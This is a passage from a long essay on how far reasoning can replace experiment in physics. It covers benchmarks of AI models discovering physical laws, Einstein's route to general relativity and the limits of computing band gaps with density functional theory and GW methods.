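Noticing the anomaly was often the harder part. In another scene, a hidden force pushes the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the agent pushes or throws anything. When GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, it postponed its planned test and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan. Models also reported anomalies that weren't there. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the ordinary scene because they claimed altered laws or gave unsupported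 explanations.

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-6-Astra under different conditions. Telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6% and reduced the number of turns it used. Removing its ability to build equipment cut the rate to 4.8%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made little difference (16.7% against 14.3%), because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way. These differences amount to a handful of attempts, so chance may explain part of them.

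### AI-Newton: finding the concepts as well as the laws

The language models in these tests started with the concepts of mass and force. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a system that had to come up with such concepts itself. They gave it data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including positions, times and spring lengths, and added random errors to the data. They also gave it the geometry of each experiment, such as which spring was attached to which ball, and the ability to use algebra and differentiation.

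The system began with simple quantities such as velocity, the rate at which position changes. To define mass, it hung different balls from the same spring and measured the stretch, so a ball that stretched the spring twice as far had twice the mass. It then found that kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays constant when balls bounce off each other elastically. That rule failed in experiments with springs, so the system searched for a simple term that would correct it, and found the energy stored in a spring. By extending rules in this way, it reached the general law of conservation of energy, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. On average, it produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws.

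The claim in the paper's subtitle that the system works "without Prior Physical Knowledge" is too strong. People who knew Newtonian mechanics chose the experiments, divided the objects into balls and springs, and supplied the kind of mathematics in which Newton's laws can be written briefly. The system also had built-in categories for properties that belong to an object and for universal constants. But Fang and colleagues found that the system still made its main discoveries when they removed some experiments at random, so it didn't depend on one lucky example.

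AI-Newton is therefore good evidence that a machine can derive physical concepts from suitable measurements. It doesn't show that a machine could do so from whatever data happened to exist, which was titotal's objection to the falling-apple example. Because the simulator obeyed Newton's laws exactly, no analysis of its data could have revealed where those laws fail in the real world.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

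A system can also predict very well without finding the law. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It then predicted each planet's next position in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests what a network assumes when it has little information:

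1. Take 100 points from different orbits and give each a number calculated from the planet's Newtonian state, meaning its mass, relative position and relative velocity.
2. Train the network briefly to predict those numbers.
3. Ask it for the numbers at points it has not seen.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of numbers, each calculated in a different way.

A network that relied on Newton's mechanics would give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state. This one often did not, and it also often gave similar answers for very different states.

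Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of gravity, and searched for a short formula that matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same search to a comparison method that had access to the true states, it found Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

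In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the network's design in *From Kepler to Newton*. The network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started by treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which ones were close together. They trained new networks on ordinary numbers, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each could see. A network that saw 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse, while one that saw only two represented the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's law, so this restriction gave the network a strong hint.

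The ellipse networks predicted more accurately because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force.

The difference between knowing the force law and extending the orbit's curve would matter in a new regime. Suppose a star suddenly loses more than half its mass while a planet is moving around it in a circle. The planet's speed is √(GM/r), where M is the star's old mass. The escape speed was √(2GM/r), but with less than half of M remaining, it falls below the planet's speed, and the planet escapes. Someone who knows Newton's law and the new mass can work this out. Extending the old curve would wrongly predict another orbit, and data from millions more orbits around stars of constant mass would not correct the mistake. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues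 expect networks that represent forces to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that larger networks won't solve this problem, because they learn which things occur together, while science requires knowing what happens when someone intervenes. This fits the orbit data, in which nothing disturbs a star, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Newton worked out the law of gravitation without disturbing a planet.

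### How far better analysis can replace experiments

Wiemann and colleagues gave models 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds in DiscoverPhysics. Claude Opus 4.7 improved with every increase. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but hardly improved after 4, apparently because it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the constants. Both did worse when the simulator placed the test particles at random instead of letting them choose. The open-source models did about equally well either way, so they gained little from choosing their own experiments.

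*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) varied the budget much more. It gave agents a set of variables with meaningless names and a limited budget for observations and experiments, then asked which variables directly affect an outcome. Turning up a thermostat, for example, warms a room only indirectly, by controlling the heater. To find that out, an experimenter has to run a controlled experiment, changing the thermostat while holding the heater's output fixed.

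Increasing one agent's data-collection budget 125-fold raised its share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%. On the same problems, the agent did even better with the original budget and four basic statistical tools, which let it learn more from observations that used little of the budget. Without the tools, it had been wasting much of the information in its data. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, solved all 15 problems in a set that Liu, Peng and colleagues used to compare models.

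Once the analysis is competent, however, cutting the data makes it much less likely to find the right answer. A standard statistical procedure was right in 299 of 300 trials with the normal budget, but in only 60 of 300 with a fifth of it. A better procedure would probably lose less accuracy, but noise would still limit it. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 16σ²/δ² measurements per group to detect a difference reliably, where δ is the size of the difference and σ is the typical size of the noise. If the noise is 1, a difference of 0.5 takes 64 measurements per group, and a difference of 0.25 takes 256. A clever design can study several variables in the same experiment, but better reasoning can't reduce the noise in the individual measurements.

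These problems are easier than physics in one important way, because the agent sees a complete list of the variables. They contain nothing like the invisible particles that the models in DiscoverPhysics failed to handle.

### What the scores imply about a superintelligence

Defenders of the strong claim can fairly attribute most of these failures to the limits of present systems. The models ignored results that contradicted their hypotheses, measured at the wrong times and stopped with most of their budget unused. A superintelligence would presumably avoid these mistakes, so the low scores don't show that the laws were impossible to find with so little data.

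Newer models have also improved quickly. In the May 2026 DiscoverPhysics results, GPT-5.4 passed 4.5% of worlds in five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that larger models will overcome every weakness. It argues that models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments, and that training on human preferences pushes their ideas towards the consensus. If that is right, progress could stall until developers change how they train models, though these problems wouldn't limit a superintelligence built in some other way.

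A rising pass rate with 16 rounds would show that newer models make better use of those rounds. Tracking how many experiments each generation needs to reach the same pass rate would be more informative about the moderate claim. If that number kept falling, intelligence would be replacing experiments. If it levelled off while the models kept improving in other ways, reasoning probably couldn't replace the remaining experiments.

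Neither trend would establish the strong claim, because agents in DiscoverPhysics can experiment in the same conditions they later make predictions about. A stricter test would require predictions for conditions the agent couldn't measure. In the oscillator world, an agent might be allowed to measure only up to t = 0.1 and then have to predict the motion at t = 2. As with the spring, its measurements could fit two laws that give different predictions for later times, such as one in which the pull fades away for good and one in which it turns into a push.

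## General relativity: a theory reached from few observations

Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, using only measurements made in weak gravity. A century later, it correctly described the collision of two black holes. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares present Einstein as having deduced a great deal from very little data. He used few observations, but each ruled out a large class of theories, unlike three webcam frames of an apple.

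### What Einstein had to work with

Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, conflicted with Newton's law of gravitation. In special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly. If the Sun vanished, under Newton's law the Earth would leave its orbit about eight minutes before anyone on Earth saw the Sun go dark. Einstein could see this conflict without a new measurement, but many possible laws of gravitation would have resolved it.

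The measured equality of inertial and gravitational mass narrowed the choice of theories. A body's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton's theory gives no reason for the two to be equal, but if they are, everything falls at the same rate. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reports that Newton's pendulum experiments showed they were equal to within one part in a thousand, and that the physicist Loránd Eötvös reached one part in a billion. Einstein later recalled trusting the equality before he knew of Eötvös's work.

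In 1907 this led him to the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody inside a small closed lift can tell gravity from acceleration. Two predictions follow with almost no mathematics. A light beam crossing a lift that is accelerating upward hits the far wall slightly low, because the lift moves up while the light crosses, so gravity should bend light. If the lift accelerates at a rate g, light sent from the floor takes a time h/c to reach a ceiling at height h, and the ceiling gains a speed of gh/c in that time. The light therefore arrives with its frequency lowered by a fraction gh/c², so a clock on the floor runs slower than one on the ceiling.

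The equivalence principle excluded any theory in which lead and wood fall differently. Combined with E = mc², it also excluded theories in which gravitational fields simply add up. Energy has weight and a gravitational field contains energy, so the field is itself a source of gravity.

To turn this into equations, Einstein needed Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which he learned from 1912 with the help of a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. He wanted equations that hold in every system of coordinates and reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and motion is slow. Very few equations meet both conditions. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that if the equations are built only from the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime and contain nothing beyond second derivatives, they must be Einstein's, with two constants left to measure. One is Newton's G, and the other is the cosmological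 constant, which can make the expansion of the universe speed up. Thought experiments about a lift can't determine the cosmological constant's value, and astronomers had no good evidence that it differed from zero until they studied distant exploding stars in 1998.

Einstein and Grossmann nearly had the equations by 1913. They rejected a curvature term very close to the right one because they wrongly believed it couldn't reproduce Newton's law, and they published ten clumsier equations instead. Einstein took over two years to correct the mistake. It didn't result from a missing observation, so a better reasoner could plausibly have avoided the delay.

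Mercury provided a check. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the turning. About 43 arcseconds a century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the draft theory gave only 18. The final theory gives an extra turn per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43.0 arcseconds, and the formula contains no constant that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

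### Neptune and Vulcan

Before Einstein, many astronomers attributed the extra turning of Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet. They had a good precedent. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Johann Galle, in Berlin, searched there on 23 September and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the calculated position, even though Le Verrier had wrongly put its orbit at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 30.

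In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, used the same reasoning to attribute an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet. An amateur astronomer soon reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses for about fifty years, but it doesn't exist.

Uranus and Mercury both moved differently from what astronomers had calculated. Either an unseen mass or a faulty law could have been responsible, and the orbits alone could not settle which. Einstein's correction is largest for Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun. For Uranus it is about 0.002 arcseconds a century, too small for anyone to notice in 1846. But without a rival theory, astronomers in 1859 had little reason to expect Newton's law to fail near the Sun, and the discovery of Neptune gave them a strong reason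 to trust it.

A more careful reasoner might have doubted Vulcan because a planet massive enough to disturb Mercury should have been easy to see during an eclipse. Le Verrier considered a ring of small bodies for this reason, and in 1906 Hugo von Seeliger showed that a cloud of dust could produce the same disturbance.

Astronomers face a similar choice today. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit too fast for the visible matter to hold them. Most physicists infer unseen matter, as Le Verrier did with Neptune, while a minority would change the law of gravity.

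### The wait for the 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares write that eight years passed before general relativity was tested on new data, and that the delay did not hold up real progress because careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right.

The eight years run from 1911 to 1919, and the theory was unfinished for more than half of that time. In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle, which captures the slowing of time near the Sun, to predict that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (0.87 with modern values of the constants). In the 1915 theory, space near the Sun is also curved, which doubles the bending to 1.75 arcseconds. The eclipse of 29 May 1919 came three and a half years after the theory was finished.

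An earlier test might have saved Einstein some time. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to photograph the eclipse of 21 August 1914, but Germany had just declared war on Russia, and the Russians interned him. Good photographs would have shown starlight bending about twice as much as Einstein then expected. His draft theory still assumed that space stays flat around a body like the Sun, the assumption that had led him and Grossmann to reject the better equations. The photographs would therefore have pointed to the mistake more than a year before he corrected it. He might have explained them away, since he had kept the draft despite its wrong result for Mercury.

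By 1916 the case for the finished theory was much stronger. The table compares it with some alternatives, including one by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, in which gravity doesn't bend light and Mercury's ellipse turns slightly backwards:

| Theory | Mercury's extra turning (arcseconds per century) | Bending of light at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Higher clocks run faster |
|---|---|---|---|
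| Newton, light unaffected by gravity | 0 | 0 | No |
| Newton, light falls like matter | 0 | 0.87 | No |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 | Yes |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 | Yes |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Observed | 43 | 1.98 ± 0.12 and 1.61 ± 0.30 (1919) | Yes |

Only general relativity matches Mercury's orbit, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that existing data provided most of what was needed to identify the theory. Physicists also built on the theory before the eclipse observations. By the end of 1917, Karl Schwarzschild had solved the equations for the space around a star, and Einstein had predicted gravitational waves and applied the theory to the universe as a whole.

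The eclipse did add evidence, because Seeliger's dust could have reconciled Newton's law with Mercury's orbit but would not have bent starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. The measurements matched Einstein's prediction less closely than Yudkowsky and Soares's word "precisely" implies. The two results in the table came from Brazil and the island of Príncipe. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93 arcseconds, close to half of Einstein's prediction, but the astronomers discarded that result because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror.

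The wait did little harm, partly because nobody in 1916 was building anything that depended on the answer. Sixty years later, engineers were building navigation satellites that depended on it.

### Clocks in orbit

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites. This would have tested less than the eclipse observations did, because any theory that includes the equivalence principle predicts that higher clocks run faster. The result would have counted against Newton's theory without distinguishing general relativity from Nordström's theory or Einstein's mistaken draft.

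They also write that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The history of NTS-2, an American satellite that tested technology for GPS, is a little different. Its engineers fitted a circuit that could lower the clock signal's frequency by the amount relativity requires. The engineers launched it on 23 June 1977 with the circuit switched off, and for about 20 days they compared its clock with clocks on the ground.

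The satellite's height should make its clock gain about 46 microseconds a day, and its speed should make it lose about 7. The predicted net gain was 38.6 microseconds a day, or 446.5 parts in 10¹². The engineers measured 442.5 parts in 10¹², which matched the prediction within the clock's margin of error, and then switched the correction on. If the prediction had failed, they could have left the correction off without needing a second clock. Builders of later GPS satellites set the clocks to run slow before launch.

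The general point still holds, since people who are unsure of a theory can sometimes build for both possibilities. But doing so was easy here because the engineers knew both options, which differed in a single number. They still ran the test, in orbit, where they could correct a wrong guess with a command from the ground and keep the satellite.

### Why the theory held so far outside its first data

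The quantity GM/(rc²) measures how strong gravity is in Einstein's theory. It is about one part in 40 million at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and about 20 million times larger, one half, at the edge of a black hole. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the Sun. The signal matched what physicists had calculated from Einstein's equations.

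Einstein's equations could predict that signal, while a curve fitted to Mercury's orbit could not, because the principles behind the equations leave little room for adjustment. A change that affects black holes will often spoil the agreement with something already measured. This did not guarantee that the prediction would be right, since some theories with extra fields agree with Einstein's in the solar system but differ from it near very dense objects.

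Effective theories help explain when a law can be trusted outside its original range. An effective theory describes a limited range of energies using only the ingredients that matter there, and represents the effects of everything heavier with a few measured constants. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that this separation of scales may be why simple laws describe nature so well, because it let physicists discover them one scale at a time.

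Suppose two light particles interact by exchanging a heavy one of mass M. In units where the speed of light is 1, the strength of the interaction is roughly

g² / (M² + q²) = (g²/M²) × (1 − q²/M² + …)

where q is the momentum they exchange and g measures how strongly they couple to the heavy particle. When q is much smaller than M, the first term, g²/M², is nearly the whole answer. The term that would reveal the heavy particle's mass is smaller by a factor of q²/M².

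Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay worked well with a single constant and no W boson, the particle responsible for the decay. The W has a mass of about 80 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. A typical beta decay involves about 0.001 GeV, so the correction to Fermi's theory is about (0.001/80)², or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Physicists couldn't work out the W's mass M from Fermi's constant, because the constant depends on g²/M², where g is the coupling, and a particle ten times as heavy with ten times the coupling would give the same value. At an energy of 8 GeV the correction would be about 1%, and near 80 GeV Fermi's theory breaks down.

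Reasoning can sometimes overcome this. In the 1960s physicists proposed a theory that combines the weak force with electromagnetism and connects their couplings. They used it with measurements at lower energies to predict the W boson's mass before the European laboratory CERN found the particle in 1983. But the theory didn't fix the mass of the Higgs boson, so physicists had to search a wide range before finding it at 125 GeV in 2012.

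The obstacle is far greater for quantum gravity. Physicists expect its effects to become large at around 10¹⁹ GeV, while the biggest accelerator reaches about 10⁴ GeV. The ratio of these energies is about 10⁻¹⁵, and its square is about 10⁻³⁰. Unless quantum gravity also causes something that no other process can, existing data may contain almost no usable trace of it.

The same estimate makes LIGO's result less surprising. Gravity near those black holes was strong, but they were tens of kilometres or more across, while quantum gravity should matter at lengths of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. The simplest quantum corrections would be around one part in 10⁸⁰. LIGO tested Einstein's equations in a regime that was new to observers but still far from the one where physicists expect them to fail.

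### Language models that have read only old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed using Einstein's discovery as a test of general intelligence. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

The test is easier than it sounds because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, before that date, so the model could read it. The model would still have to do the work of 1912 to 1915, which was mostly a search for the right mathematics.

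Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used an earlier cutoff, training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), he gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment, so he supplied the central idea of general relativity himself.

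Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. *Introducing talkie* announces a larger model, which Nick Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correctly named the person who was American president in 1936. Later knowledge can enter through library stamps, catalogue entries and later editors' notes in scanned books, or through the modern models that developers often use to teach a historical one how to answer questions. If such a model did produce Einstein's equations, its developers would first have to check that its training text included no pages about Einstein.

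Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed modern additions from the text and trained the model to converse using answers built almost entirely from words in the original documents. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier events.

The cleaner model isn't very capable. On a set of difficult school science questions, mostly with four options, it scored 27.9%, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, scored 51.6%. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain some of the gap. Papers from the Royal Society made up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and Riemann and Einstein published mainly in German. If a model like this failed to find general relativity, that would be very weak evidence about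 what a superintelligence could do.

### Whether language models can make Einstein's leap

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail even a perfect version of the test. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction is working out what follows from premises, induction is generalising from many cases, and abduction is proposing a new explanation for a surprising fact.

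Zahavy argues that induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the data so well that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction could not have supplied the equivalence principle, because the principle was itself a premise. Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and a language model has no such physical experience. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's premises could plausibly derive the equations, and even catch the error of 1913. He thinks simulated worlds in which an AI can act might provide the missing step.

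Zahavy's claim about induction depends on how a system weighs its errors. Mercury's discrepancy of 43 arcseconds is tiny compared with a full circle, but it was about 20 times the measurement uncertainty. The conflict between Newton's law and special relativity was another sign of trouble, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could have spotted it.

Other writers doubt that the leap requires a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the exchange of a massless spin-2 particle. That route wasn't open in 1915 because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. It also still needs observations to rule out a spin-0 particle, which would give a theory like Nordström's, in which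 light doesn't bend.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues more narrowly that some discoveries consist of recognising two separately developed structures as the same thing, and that a good diagram can be enough for this. In Farmer's example, a model given a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves proposed, and then verified, that the mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. Farmer claims only that this case shows such a step is possible, not that models can do it reliably. The equivalence principle may be the same type of discovery, since it identifies gravitational mass with inertial mass.

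Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who needed no bodily experience to propose in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. They conclude that models lack something deeper than a body, namely physical consequences for being wrong. Planck had new infrared measurements in October 1900 and found a formula that fitted them before he could justify it, so Balani and Panda are mistaken when they write that he had no dataset to compress. Shalyt and colleagues class his early formula with Kepler's laws, as equations fitted to data. It is also unclear what physical consequences Planck would have faced for keeping the old theory.

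Experiments on AI models have so far tested only part of what Einstein did. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested 14 models on 259 formal problems, including some in which the stated constraints ruled out the answer a model would naturally give. Several models dropped that answer and found a correct one. But the problems gave them the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself to treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a constraint.

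Shalyt and colleagues find no case in which an AI has successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. They think new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which of them deserve years of work. As evidence that creativity isn't the obstacle, they cite AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

In Einstein's case, a calculation could have replaced some of that judgement. A system that generated thousands of theories of gravity in 1911 could have calculated Mercury's orbit under each and discarded nearly all of them. Physicists searching for a theory of quantum gravity have no comparable measurement to check against, because the expected effects of quantum gravity are too small to measure at the energies they can reach.

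## Materials: known laws whose consequences are hard to compute

Physicists have known the laws of ordinary solids and molecules for about a century, whereas the law of quantum gravity is still unknown. In 1929 Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were already known. The remaining difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (original wording, reproduced by the University of Rochester). Dirac wanted approximate methods that would explain complex atoms without too much computation.

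Materials are therefore a good test of the narrower strong claim, that everything about ordinary matter should follow from known laws by calculation. Almost all of the difficulty is in computing what those laws imply.

### Why nobody solves the exact equation

The equation is Schrödinger's, HΨ = EΨ. For electrons around fixed nuclei, H is the sum of terms for the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another. E is the total energy. The wavefunction Ψ assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons, and the square of that number gives the arrangement's probability.

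Physicists could solve the equation for one electron at a time if electrons didn't repel each other, but the repulsion makes each electron's likely position depend on the positions of all the others.

titotal shows the cost with table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. A coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension gives each electron 1,000 possible positions. The wavefunction of one electron then takes 1,000 numbers to write down, and that of two electrons takes a million. For 28 electrons it takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

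Electrons are interchangeable, so many of those numbers repeat. With 14 electrons of each spin, about 10⁶² independent numbers remain. That is still far too many for any computer, no matter how intelligent its designer is. A superintelligence would have to do what physicists already do and find an approximation that leaves out nearly all of the numbers.

### Approximating the band gap

titotal's example of a useful quantity is the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%, given only its chemical composition and crystal structure.

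Most researchers would start with density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point. On the salt grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the lowest possible energy. The rule that turns a density into an energy is called the universal functional. It exists, but nobody has an exact version that a computer could use, so physicists approximate part of it. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud of the same density.

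The local density approximation (LDA) is fast but predicts band gaps about 50% too small, according to *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025). An LED with a band gap of 2.7 electronvolts emits blue light at about 460 nanometres. A calculation that halved the gap would predict invisible infrared light at about 920 nanometres.

The GW method usually starts from a DFT result and corrects it. G describes how an added or missing electron moves through the material, and W is the repulsion between two electrons after the others have shifted to shield them from each other. GW is usually more accurate than LDA, but its cost grows faster. The time for an LDA calculation rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a conventional GW calculation rises with the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 outer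 electrons on a 128-core computer, titotal's example works out like this:

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Better algorithms make the last figure far too pessimistic. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports GW energies for a silicon cluster with 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons. Each energy took minutes to calculate on about 1,000 graphics processors. titotal's formula would give about 2.9 million years for that many electrons, and a computer 10,000 times as powerful would still need 290 years, so most of the improvement came from the method. Conventional GW adds up contributions from an enormous number of pairs of electron states. The newer method averages over random mixtures of states instead. The number of mixtures it needs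 doesn't grow with the size of the system, so computing time rises only slightly faster than the number of electrons.

The random averaging adds an error of less than 0.03 eV, but GW's own errors are much larger. Großmann and colleagues compared several methods with measured band gaps. For the 94 materials on which they had results from every method, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error (eV) | Average error (%) |
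|---|---|---|
| DFT with the HSE06 functional | 0.82 | 38 |
| DFT with the mBJ functional | 0.58 | 35 |
| One-step GW, simplified shielding | 0.46 | 35 |
| One-step GW, full shielding | 0.31 | 29 |
| GW repeated until the answer stops changing | 0.60 | 42 |
| The same, with the attraction between electrons and the gaps they leave | 0.30 | 30 |

The same absolute error is a larger percentage of a narrow band gap. For lead telluride, one calculation gave 0.34 eV against a measured 0.19 eV, so a difference of 0.15 eV is a 79% error. Even so, no method comes near titotal's 1% standard. titotal had reached the same conclusion from older results, in which quick GW calculations were sometimes off by 20% or more and the best were off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

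The table also shows that a more rigorous method can give worse answers. One-step GW starts from LDA, which exaggerates how well electrons shield one another, and then uses a formula for W that understates the shielding. The two errors partly cancel. Repeating the calculation removes only the first error, so the predicted gaps are about 15% too large.

Even the best method is accurate for diamond partly by luck. It gives a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but it leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV. Another error happens to offset this omission. The same method could be wrong for a material where the errors don't cancel, and its result for diamond wouldn't reveal the problem. One-step GW with full shielding looks almost as accurate in the table, but it gives silver fluoride a gap of 0.91 eV, while the measured value is about 2.8 eV.

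Researchers can also use calculations to correct experimental values. The benchmark's reference measurement of beryllium selenide's band gap was 5.5 eV, while the best calculation gave 3.98 eV. Großmann and colleagues found a later experiment that had measured 3.8 ± 0.2 eV. The earlier experiment had apparently measured a different, larger gap. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably cite this as a case where someone with a good theory would have learned more from existing data than from trusting the reference measurement. But Großmann and colleagues had reason to trust their theory over that measurement because they had compared the theory's results with measurements of about a hundred other materials.

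titotal argues that mathematics sets a hard limit on how accurate any calculation can be in a given time, and that nobody should assume a superintelligence would get around it. That is true, but nobody knows where the limit is for band gaps. One reader asked titotal whether physicists would still be using GW for diamond after another century of work. Random averaging has already made GW far cheaper than titotal's formula implies, so better methods may well turn up, but faster calculations haven't yet brought the accuracy titotal asked for.

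### What complexity theory proves

Computer scientists have proved some limits on these calculations. They call a problem NP if an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In the quantum counterpart, QMA, a quantum computer does the checking and the proposed solution can be a quantum state. Most experts believe the hardest problems in both classes take exponentially long to solve, but nobody has proved it.

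Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, showed that a fast and accurate universal functional would make it possible to quickly solve every problem in QMA, including every problem in NP. If some of those problems can't be solved quickly, as experts believe, then no such functional exists for a superintelligence to find.

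In practice, chemists build the wavefunction from a limited set of orbitals, which are patterns that single electrons can occupy. In *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021), O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues proved that it is as hard as any problem in QMA to decide whether the lowest energy available with those orbitals is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one. Even quantum computers therefore probably can't solve every case quickly.

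Both results concern worst cases, which look nothing like real materials. O'Gorman and colleagues encoded a hard problem in the shapes of the orbitals and used no nuclei at all. They left open whether the problem stays hard with good orbitals and with nuclei at fixed positions as the only source of outside force, which is the case chemists care about. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) also cautions that a worst-case proof establishes that a wall exists but gives no "indication of the distance from the wall".

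There is also a physical reason to expect real materials to be easier. If a quantum computer would need billions of years to find a material's lowest-energy state, the material probably won't reach that state as it cools. It will get stuck in some other arrangement, as molten glass does when it hardens without forming crystals. Engineers need to know which arrangement actually forms, and this can depend on the material's composition and how fast it cooled. When it does, the obstacle to predicting it is partly missing facts about the sample, as well as the difficulty of the computation.

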